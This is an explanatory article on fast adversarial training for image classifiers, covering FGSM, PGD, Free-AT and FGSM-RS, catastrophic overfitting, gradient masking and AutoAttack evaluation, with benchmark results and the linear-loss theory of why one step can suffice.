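# Why Fast Adversarial Training Makes Neural Networks More Robust

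## What is fast adversarial training?

Fast adversarial training is a family of methods for making neural networks resistant to small malicious changes in their input, using not much more computation than ordinary training. Most of the research is on image classifiers.

A classifier takes an image x, stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible class. The scores depend on the network's weights, θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is near zero when the network gives the correct class almost all the probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little) and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This takes one forward pass through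 the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient.

The backward pass can also continue to the input pixels, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. An attacker can use this gradient to see whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the network misclassifies it. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Most work on fast adversarial training measures the change δ in the l∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. A budget of ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. Digital images usually store 256 levels of brightness, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. The common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection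 of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight levels up or down.

Many small changes to pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average magnitude of a weight. The total change therefore grows with n, while the change to each pixel stays tiny. The same method works on neural networks, and the paper argues that this is because they behave linearly enough.

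### The min-max objective and two ways to attack it

Adversarial training replaces clean training images with adversarial ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into one formula, which later work on the subject has mostly kept:

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

E stands for the average over images and their labels. The trainer chooses weights to minimise the loss that remains after an attacker has made the change, within the budget, that raises it most. If this inner maximum is small for some image, no permitted change can fool the network on it. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so in practice everybody approximates it.

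The cheapest approximation treats the loss around the image as a straight line (a plane, strictly): L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ. On a plane the best move is to push every pixel the full distance ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same 2014 paper. FGSM finds the true maximum of the loss if the input gradient is constant throughout the budget, but the point it finds may be far from the maximum if the gradient varies.

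Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time. It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) )

where α is the step size and "clip" cuts every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different maxima, far apart from each other, but with almost the same loss. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and PGD has been a standard yardstick ever since. Evaluators usually give it more steps than the trainer did, and several restarts.

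Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update requires another pair. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that seven-step training on CIFAR-10 takes about four days on one graphics card.

### How the cheap methods save work

Plain FGSM training is PGD training with a single step of size ε, the perturbation budget. For each batch of images, it runs one forward and backward pass to compute the input gradient, adds ε times the sign of that gradient to the images, and runs a second forward and backward pass on the altered images to update the weights. The number of passes doesn't depend on ε.

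Shafahi and colleagues went further with a method they called "free" adversarial training, or Free-AT. They noticed that the backward pass for the weight update already does nearly all the work of computing the input gradient, so one pass can serve both purposes. The difficulty is timing, because the attack that comes out of a pass is ready only after the network has trained on that batch. Their answer was to train on the same batch m times in a row. Each replay goes as follows:

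1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Use the gradient with respect to the weights to update the weights.
3. Use the gradient with respect to the input to update the attack: δ ← clip( δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL) ).

After m replays, training moves to the next batch, starting from the current δ. Dividing the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m keeps the total amount of computation the same. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for an ordinary network and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, was 46.8% against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. However, replay means the network sees each image on fewer separate passes through the data, and large values of m reduce accuracy on clean images.

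FGSM-RS, FGSM training with a random start, is the third cheap method and the one that set off most of the later argument. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, first draw a random perturbation η, each entry uniformly between −ε and ε, and then take one gradient step from there:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

The recommended step size α is 1.25ε, slightly larger than the budget ε, because a step of ε from a random interior point often stops short of the boundary. The random draw adds almost no computation, so the method takes about as much compute as plain FGSM.

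| Training method | Passes for the attack | Passes for the weights | Total per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Free-AT | shared | shared | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 1 | 11 |

(One "pass" here is a forward and a backward pass together.)

Measured training times are close to the 1 : 2 : 8 ratio in the table. Wong and colleagues timed one epoch on CIFAR-10 at 13 seconds with Free-AT, 25 with FGSM-RS and 105 with seven-step PGD. Free-AT is not the fastest over a whole run, because it needs more epochs. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) estimate that it needs 96 epochs and the others 30, so it takes 1.6 times as much computation as FGSM overall.

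Wong and colleagues reported training a robust CIFAR-10 network in six minutes, where PGD had taken 80 hours. Most of that speedup came from a faster learning-rate schedule, half-precision arithmetic and a different network, rather than from the single-step attack. With the same schedule and arithmetic, seven-step PGD reached the same 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes, so the single step itself made training a little under three times faster, which is still useful. More fast methods have since appeared. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods, and in its runs plain FGSM training took about 2,000 seconds, against 7,000 for PGD.

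### A method that failed and then worked

FGSM training is the oldest of these methods. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM examples fooled the same kind of network 89.4% of the time without adversarial training and 17.9% of the time with it. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples.

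These tests used the same attack the network had trained on, and results published two years later showed the weakness of testing that way. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied one-step training to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. It used a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class the network rates as least likely. The trained network scored about 74% against this one-step attack, nearly as high as on clean images. Against the many-step version, it scored 29% at a budget of 2/255 and 1.5% at 16/255, only slightly better than a network with no adversarial training (23% and 0.7%).

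They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples could classify those examples better than clean images, an effect they named label leaking. They attributed this to the network learning to recognise the label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes using the correct label.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how one-step training can fail even when its loss goes to zero. The loss can reach zero because the network is robust and no nearby image has a high loss. It can also reach zero because the loss surface bends so sharply near each training image that the gradient there doesn't point toward adversarial examples, and the one-step attack produces harmless changes. Adversarial examples still exist, but FGSM no longer finds them. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem, called gradient masking, in the ImageNet network of the year before.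 The average cosine between its one-step and many-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary network.

Mądry and colleagues reported the same failure on smaller problems when the perturbation budget ε was large. Their FGSM-trained networks showed no robustness against PGD. They also noted that for small ε, the loss is often linear enough that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same adversarial examples, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on. Both papers appeared at ICLR in 2018, and for a while researchers largely dismissed one-step training.

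Wong, Rice and Kolter came back to it because of Free-AT. Each of its attack updates is an FGSM step of full size, and yet the resulting networks withstood PGD. One difference was the starting point, since Free-AT begins from whatever perturbation the previous batch left behind. There is little reason why a perturbation made for other images should suit the new ones, so they guessed that any start other than zero might do. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts, they got:

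- 0.00% robust accuracy with FGSM from a zero start
- 42.4% starting from the previous batch's perturbation
- 44.0% from a random start
- 46.1% from a random start with the step lengthened to 10/255
- 0.00% again with the step lengthened to 16/255.

"Fast Is Better Than Free" describes this method as as effective as PGD training, which is a little generous, since it reached 46% and seven-step PGD reached 50.7% with the paper's own fast recipe. But that gap is small compared with the gain from nothing to 46%, achieved with a method that most people had given up on.

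Not every random start is enough. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a version that took a random step of half the budget, then a gradient step of the other half. When Wong and colleagues trained with it on MNIST over ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

### Catastrophic overfitting

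The zeros in these results have a common cause, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two, robust accuracy against many-step attacks falls from a respectable level to near zero. The network still resists the one-step attack it trains on, and its accuracy under that attack usually rises sharply. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

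Plain FGSM training works up to a point and then fails completely, and that point depends on the budget. De Jorge and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at a range of budgets. At 6/255, plain FGSM gave 56.3% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for ten-step PGD. At 8/255, it gave zero, compared with 51.3% for PGD. FGSM with a random start still reached 46.1% at 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255.

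Theory offers no obvious reason why training against a weak attack should protect a network against strong ones. The loss at the FGSM point is only a lower bound on the true inner maximum, so reducing it doesn't guarantee a low maximum. Mądry and colleagues justified their own method with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that real networks meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and it is even harder to apply to a single step that may land far from the maximum. Wong and colleagues closed their paper by asking for a rigorous account of when approximate attacks suffice. Six years later, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still called a comprehensive understanding of the collapse elusive.

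## How much robustness do these methods add, and is it real?

A network trained without adversarial examples has almost no robustness at a budget of 8/255. Teymourian and colleagues trained several such networks and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The networks classified at most 2% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, most fast methods raise that figure to between 37% and 50%.

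It used to be hard to say more than that, because every paper had its own network, training schedule and data. The FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao removes most of these differences. They rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, with each method for 100 epochs, using three random seeds. All runs used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation, and no extra or synthetic images. Pan and Yao held back 1,000 training images, and for the final tests they picked the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the highest accuracy on those images under ten-step PGD.

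These are some of their results on CIFAR-10. PGD-50 is PGD with 50 steps, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.49 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 48.27 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 52.87 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
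| LIET | 55.97 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| PGD | 46.31 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

N-FGSM starts the gradient step from stronger noise than FGSM-RS does, GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points aligned, and LIET removes label information during training. All three clearly outperform FGSM-RS, whose results also vary a lot between seeds. GradAlign takes nearly three times as long as N-FGSM to reach about the same accuracy.

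### Which PGD result to compare with

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or even surpass PGD training. Plain PGD is the wrong baseline for LIET, though, even though LIET beats it by almost six points in well under half the time.

The difference is weight averaging, which means keeping a running average of the network's weights during training and testing the averaged network instead of the latest one. Pan and Yao write that they applied this to all methods, along with label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels). That can't be quite right, since they list PGD both with and without averaging. Probably only plain PGD went without it, since plain PGD needed 1.30 GB of memory while FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM and averaged PGD all needed 1.39 GB, as one would expect if they stored a second copy of the weights. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift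 the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), a later analysis of the benchmark's released runs, also treats the averaged network as part of the protocol for the fast methods.

The fair comparison is therefore with averaged PGD, at 50.49%. Averaging alone adds about six points to PGD, which is more than the best fast method's lead over plain PGD. LIET is half a point behind averaged PGD, and NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, is 0.4 points behind at 50.10%. That is still a very good result for about 40% of the training time.

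Plain FGSM scored 37% in the benchmark but zero at the same budget in the experiments of Wong, Rice and Kolter and of de Jorge and colleagues. Pan retrained it under the benchmark's protocol and found that it collapses there too, between epochs 19 and 21. Within 100 batches, the accuracy of the current weights under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while the averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% throughout. Pan also found eleven of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. In seven of these, the averaged network never collapsed. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, which left plenty of earlier checkpoints to choose from.

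The benchmark therefore measures the best network each method produces during training, and is much less informative about whether the method would have collapsed without help. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) trained networks for 200 epochs in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. FGSM-RS had 91.2% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% robust accuracy, while N-FGSM kept 37.0% robust accuracy.

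### Harder datasets

Pan and Yao repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes. The order of the methods in the table hardly changes. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy is 16.6% for FGSM, 21.4% for FGSM-RS, 24.9% for N-FGSM, 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for averaged PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures are 14.9%, 16.3%, 18.8%, 19.9% and 19.8%, in the same order.

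LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is 0.11 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the PGD runs. It is also less accurate than averaged PGD on clean images, scoring 44.8% against 48.1% on Tiny-ImageNet and 50.5% against 57.6% on CIFAR-100. A newer fast method, which Pan proposes in the later paper, beats averaged PGD on both datasets by less than one point. NuAT was the best fast method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, but it fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, below plain FGSM.

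All three datasets are collections of everyday photographs, and researchers have tuned fast methods on them for years. Teymourian and colleagues tested a less familiar dataset of medical images, PathMNIST, also at 8/255. PGD training reached 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best fast method, their own SORA, which adapts the length of the attack step during training, reached 35.5%. N-FGSM reached 1.9% and FGSM-RS 1.0%.

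The robustness these methods add depends partly on their settings. When Teymourian and colleagues halved N-FGSM's step size, its accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but fell from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. They point out that a method is no longer fast if it needs several training runs to find the right settings for each new dataset.

The PathMNIST results also show that robust accuracy can be genuine but worthless. Several networks scored exactly 18.64% on clean images and under every attack because they had learned to predict the most common class for every image. No attack can lower such a network's accuracy, since its prediction never changes.

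### How training can weaken its own attack

A network may classify an attacked image correctly because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. A weak attack is a serious concern in fast adversarial training because the attack follows the gradient of the network it is meant to fool, so changing the network's weights also changes that gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues write the two possibilities in terms of the loss at the FGSM point, x_FGSM:

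- robust solution: L(x_FGSM) ≈ max L(x + δ) ≈ 0
- degenerate solution: L(x_FGSM) ≪ max L(x + δ)

Here the maximum is over all changes within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. Its training loss is as low as the robust solution's, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

A network that Teymourian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM is an example of the degenerate solution. It classified 38% of images correctly under FGSM with a step of 3/255, 91% with a step of 5/255, and 58% with a step of 9/255. The smallest step did the most damage, although a larger attack should do more. This happens because the loss rises a short way from the image and then drops again near the distance at which the training attack lands, so FGSM skips the region of high loss. PGD, which takes smaller steps, reduced the network's accuracy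 to 0.2% at 3/255 and less than 0.1% at the larger budgets. For a network trained with ten-step PGD, accuracy under FGSM fell steadily over the same three budgets, from 71% to 64% to 51%.

Tramèr and colleagues found that training on one-step examples weakened the attack itself. This goes beyond ordinary overfitting, in which the network learns to recognise one particular kind of altered image. They used the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples to create attack images, then showed them to a different network that had no adversarial training. That network misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% when the images came from an ordinary network of the same design as the trained one. If the trained network had only learned to resist a strong attack, its attack images should have fooled the other network just as often.

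The gradients were large enough to follow, with an average size of 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, but they pointed in unhelpful directions. In the trained network, the loss after one step was on average only 7% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, compared with 19% in the ordinary network.

### Tests that expose gradient masking

A masked network still has adversarial examples nearby, so a tester can expose the masking by finding them some other way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has them, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Another sign is that an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, even though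 it could replace the image entirely.

The most obvious test is to attack the network with more steps. This is how Kurakin and colleagues discovered the weakness of their ImageNet network, and it catches most cases of catastrophic overfitting. But three steps can be too few. In Pan's FGSM run, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 was collapsing. Ten steps are not always enough either. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM's accuracy was 18.8% under PGD-10 but 1.9% under AutoAttack. In another of Pan's experiments, picking the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy selected a network that scored 43% on the held-back images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. So choosing checkpoints this way can hide a collapse by skipping the collapsed checkpoints, and it can also select a collapsed network by mistake.

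Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another. Any change that training made to the second network's gradients doesn't affect those of the first. The ImageNet network misclassified 26.6% of images under a one-step attack on its own gradients, only slightly above its 22.0% error on clean images. Its error rose to 36.3% when the perturbations came from a network that had no adversarial training.

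Tramèr and colleagues got a far larger effect when they used their half-random, half-gradient step as an attack. It raised the error to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better against this network than following the gradient. Against the ordinary version, two gradient steps worked better, as expected.

Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem because they use only the network's outputs to search for changes that make the answer worse. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared one such attack, SPSA, with FGSM, PGD and another gradient attack on a range of networks. It flagged two one-step-trained networks as masked, both trained at a budget of 16/255. The outliers also included a network whose gradients the experimenters had clipped on purpose.

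### AutoAttack

Most researchers now test robustness with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It is designed to work without being tuned for each new defence. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped increasing, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

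The second is the same algorithm with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness as a target for attacks: when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient is almost zero, and rounding on a computer can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio of differences between scores:

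DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One defence tested kept 89.5% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of the attack but 0.0% against this one.

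The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published networks. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and for 13 the gap was more than ten points.

A network can pass the usual tests for gradient masking and still be less robust than it looks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four such defences. In these networks, one term of the attack's loss outweighed the others and steered the attack in a poor direction. The accuracy measured under AutoAttack is always an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more adversarial examples.

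### The case of ELLE

ELLE, a fast method that penalises departures from a straight-line loss around each image, has the benchmark's largest gap between scores under different attacks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 50.74% under PGD-10 and 47.19% under PGD-50, but 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.27 points.

The standard deviation is more informative than the average here. No method in the benchmark exceeded 51% under AutoAttack. If ELLE's runs didn't either, one of the three must have scored near 3% and the other two between 40% and roughly 50% to produce this average and standard deviation. If the two good runs were equal, they scored about 47%. The same calculation for PGD-50 gives about 52% for the good runs and 37% for the bad one.

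In two of the three runs, ELLE probably produced a network about as robust as N-FGSM's. In the third, it produced a network with masked gradients, which still classified over a third of the images correctly under 50 steps of PGD but almost none under AutoAttack. The fifteen points by which PGD overrates ELLE are therefore an average that mostly reflects the third run. The checkpoint rule could not reliably reject that network because it relies on PGD-10.

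Other results suggest that ELLE doesn't have to fail like this. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) tuned the penalty strength of a variant, ELLE-A, separately for each dataset and saw no collapse in any setting. Teymourian and colleagues found ELLE to be the second-best fast method on PathMNIST, at 34.6%, with little variation between seeds. When they used a wider network on the same images, however, the network trained with ELLE predicted the same class for every image.

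SSAT, another single-step method, has a gap of similar size for a different reason. Its accuracy fell from 51.5% under PGD-50 to 38.3% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across three runs, so PGD must have greatly overestimated the robustness of all three.

### Which gains hold up

From PGD-50 to AutoAttack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 4.5 to 6.5 points for every other fast method in the benchmark, and by 3.7 points for averaged PGD. PGD does seem to overestimate the robustness of the fast methods slightly, by enough to change the ranking at the top. LIET leads averaged PGD by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. This overestimate is far too small to explain a rise from almost zero to nearly 50%, or the ten-point gap between FGSM and N-FGSM.

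Croce and Hein's tests of published networks gave similar results. The robust accuracy of the FGSM-RS network released by Wong, Rice and Kolter fell from a reported 46.1% to 43.2%. The PGD network of Mądry and colleagues fell by almost the same amount, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Free-AT lost a little more, falling from 46.2% to 41.5%. The networks were trained with different recipes, so these figures can be used to check each reported result but not to rank the methods.

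The results of the individual attacks also suggest that the robustness is real. The FGSM-RS network kept 53.3% accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and 45.9% under the cross-entropy version of PGD, which does. The gradient-based attack should be the stronger one when a network isn't masking its gradients. One of the broken defences in the same tests showed the reverse, with 20.4% accuracy under Square Attack and 40.0% under PGD.

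Pan checked which images survive AutoAttack, using 500 images and 16 networks that had not collapsed. The results were similar across networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between pairs (1 would mean identical orderings). For a collapsed network, the correlation was 0.39. The 0.82 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ranking the images by how hard they are to classify without any attack already gives 0.79. Still, the fast methods succeed on largely the same images as PGD training, whereas one would expect different images if their scores came from some quirk of the attack.

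Most of the robustness from fast adversarial training is real on the CIFAR datasets and Tiny-ImageNet. The best single-step methods come within about half a point of averaged PGD there, but fall at least fifteen points short on PathMNIST. A good explanation of why one step can be enough should also explain this gap.

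## When is a single gradient step enough?

One gradient step is enough when the gradient of the loss at an image predicts the loss well for all changes within the perturbation budget. This is why fast adversarial training works at small budgets and is less reliable at larger ones.

### When the loss is linear

Let g stand for the input gradient ∇ₓL at the image. If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, a perturbation δ changes it by

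g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel adds its own term, whatever the other pixels do. Since δᵢ can't exceed ε in either direction, pixel i can add at most ε|gᵢ|, and it does so when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Summing over the pixels gives

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The perturbation that reaches this maximum is the FGSM perturbation, so further steps would add nothing.

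FGSM also finds the maximum on some curved surfaces, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. If brightening a pixel raises the loss at every point within the budget, the attacker should brighten it fully, even if the slope varies. If the gradient for each pixel keeps the same sign throughout the budget, the FGSM point is the true maximum, although the loss there may differ from L(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

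### FGSM training as a penalty on the gradient

When the formula holds, FGSM training minimises the clean loss L(x) plus ε times the l1 norm of the input gradient g, so it trains the network to have small input gradients. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* for the equal mixture of clean and FGSM images that Goodfellow and colleagues had used. The mixture halves the weight of the penalty, because averaging L(x) and L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ gives L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

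FGSM training applies this penalty with less compute than adding ‖g‖₁ to the loss directly, which requires differentiating a gradient through a second, more computationally demanding round of backpropagation. FGSM training treats δ as a constant during the weight update. The signs in δ don't change when the weights move very slightly, so the derivative of g · δ with respect to the weights equals the derivative of ε‖g‖₁. An ordinary update on the FGSM image therefore has the same effect as the penalty, to first order.

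Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. The l1 penalty and the one-step attack gave nearly identical results, and those for PGD were very similar. A network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on its average gradient norm, regardless of the training method. However, the test attacks had a budget of only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A linear approximation is most likely to hold at such short distances.

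### What a gradient penalty achieves alone

Penalising the gradient on clean images works surprisingly well, but less so as the perturbation budget grows. This suggests that FGSM training is more than a gradient penalty, since otherwise the two methods should work about equally well.

In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the squared l1 norm as the penalty. At 8/255, the network classified 41% of images correctly under a set of four attacks, compared with 54% for seven-step adversarial training and 1% for an undefended network. At 2/255, it reached 82%, while the best adversarially trained network reached 83%. Training took 5 hours instead of 11 or 12.

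The largest test of this kind used ImageNet and a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image classifier. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared an l1 gradient penalty with three-step PGD training, which took 1.6 times as much compute. At a budget of 4/255, the penalty gave 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training gave 56.1%. The gap was 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. The PGD training used a budget of 4/255 throughout, so the gap might have been wider at the smaller budgets if it had trained with those instead.

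The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Robust accuracy was 6.8%, but replacing the ReLUs with GeLUs, a smooth alternative, raised it to 30.0%. With PGD training, the same replacement raised robust accuracy by only one point, from 31.6% to 32.6%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the sudden changes of slope in a ReLU network, which make a penalty on the slope hard to minimise by gradient descent. Finlay and Oberman got good results with ReLU networks, perhaps because they estimated the gradient's size from how much the loss changed over a short distance.

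*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input gradients by penalising the network's sensitivity along a few directions, recomputed at each training step. For images of 784 pixels, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Training took less compute than three-step PGD, but multi-step training was still substantially better at large perturbation budgets.

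A small gradient doesn't guarantee robustness, because the loss may rise faster than the gradient predicts. Finlay and Oberman give a condition that includes this error. They use a loss ℓ that is negative exactly when the network classifies the image correctly, and show that no perturbation within the budget can fool the network if

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + ω(ε) < 0

Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds its linear approximation. A network can therefore meet the condition if it classifies the clean image correctly with high confidence and its loss has a small gradient at that image and is nearly linear around it.

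Experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that both the size of the gradient and the straightness of the loss surface matter. Training on clean images with the GradAlign penalty added little robustness, because the penalty affects only the direction of the gradients, not their size. Combining FGSM training with an ordinary gradient penalty prevented collapse at 8/255 and gave 46.7% accuracy under PGD, close to the 47.6% of FGSM with GradAlign. At 16/255, small gradients were no longer enough to keep the linear approximation accurate, and accuracy averaged 13.6% with a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with a steady 28.9% for GradAlign.

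### How curvature makes one step fall short

A better approximation of the loss adds a second-order term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, a matrix describing how each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. If H is zero, the loss is linear and FGSM is exact.

Suppose the loss is L = x₁ + 2x₂² and the attacker starts at the origin with ε = 0.5. The gradient is (1, 4x₂), which is (1, 0) at the origin, so FGSM moves x₁ to 0.5 and leaves x₂ alone. The loss there is 0.5, as the linear formula predicts. Moving x₂ to 0.5 or −0.5 as well would add 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the true maximum is 1.0, twice the loss FGSM reaches.

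With a budget of 0.1, FGSM would reach 0.10 and the true maximum would be 0.12, so the same curvature matters much less over short distances. The example is a special case because the slope along x₂ is exactly zero at the origin. After any small random shift in x₂, the gradient would point outwards, and PGD starting there would reach 1.0 with the original budget.

One step can also overshoot. Take a single input with L = x − 2x², again starting at zero with ε = 0.5. The slope is 1, so FGSM moves to 0.5, where the loss is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as at the start. Plain FGSM training would therefore use an adversarial loss of zero for this example, although the loss rises to 0.125 at x = 0.25.

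Two measurements of the slope are enough to find this peak. The slope is 1 at the start and 0.6 after a step of 0.1. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. Teymourian and colleagues use this formula in SORA to set the maximum length of the attack step, with a running average over batches in place of the 0.6. Measuring the second slope takes almost no extra computation, because it comes from the same backward pass as the weight update, as in Free-AT.

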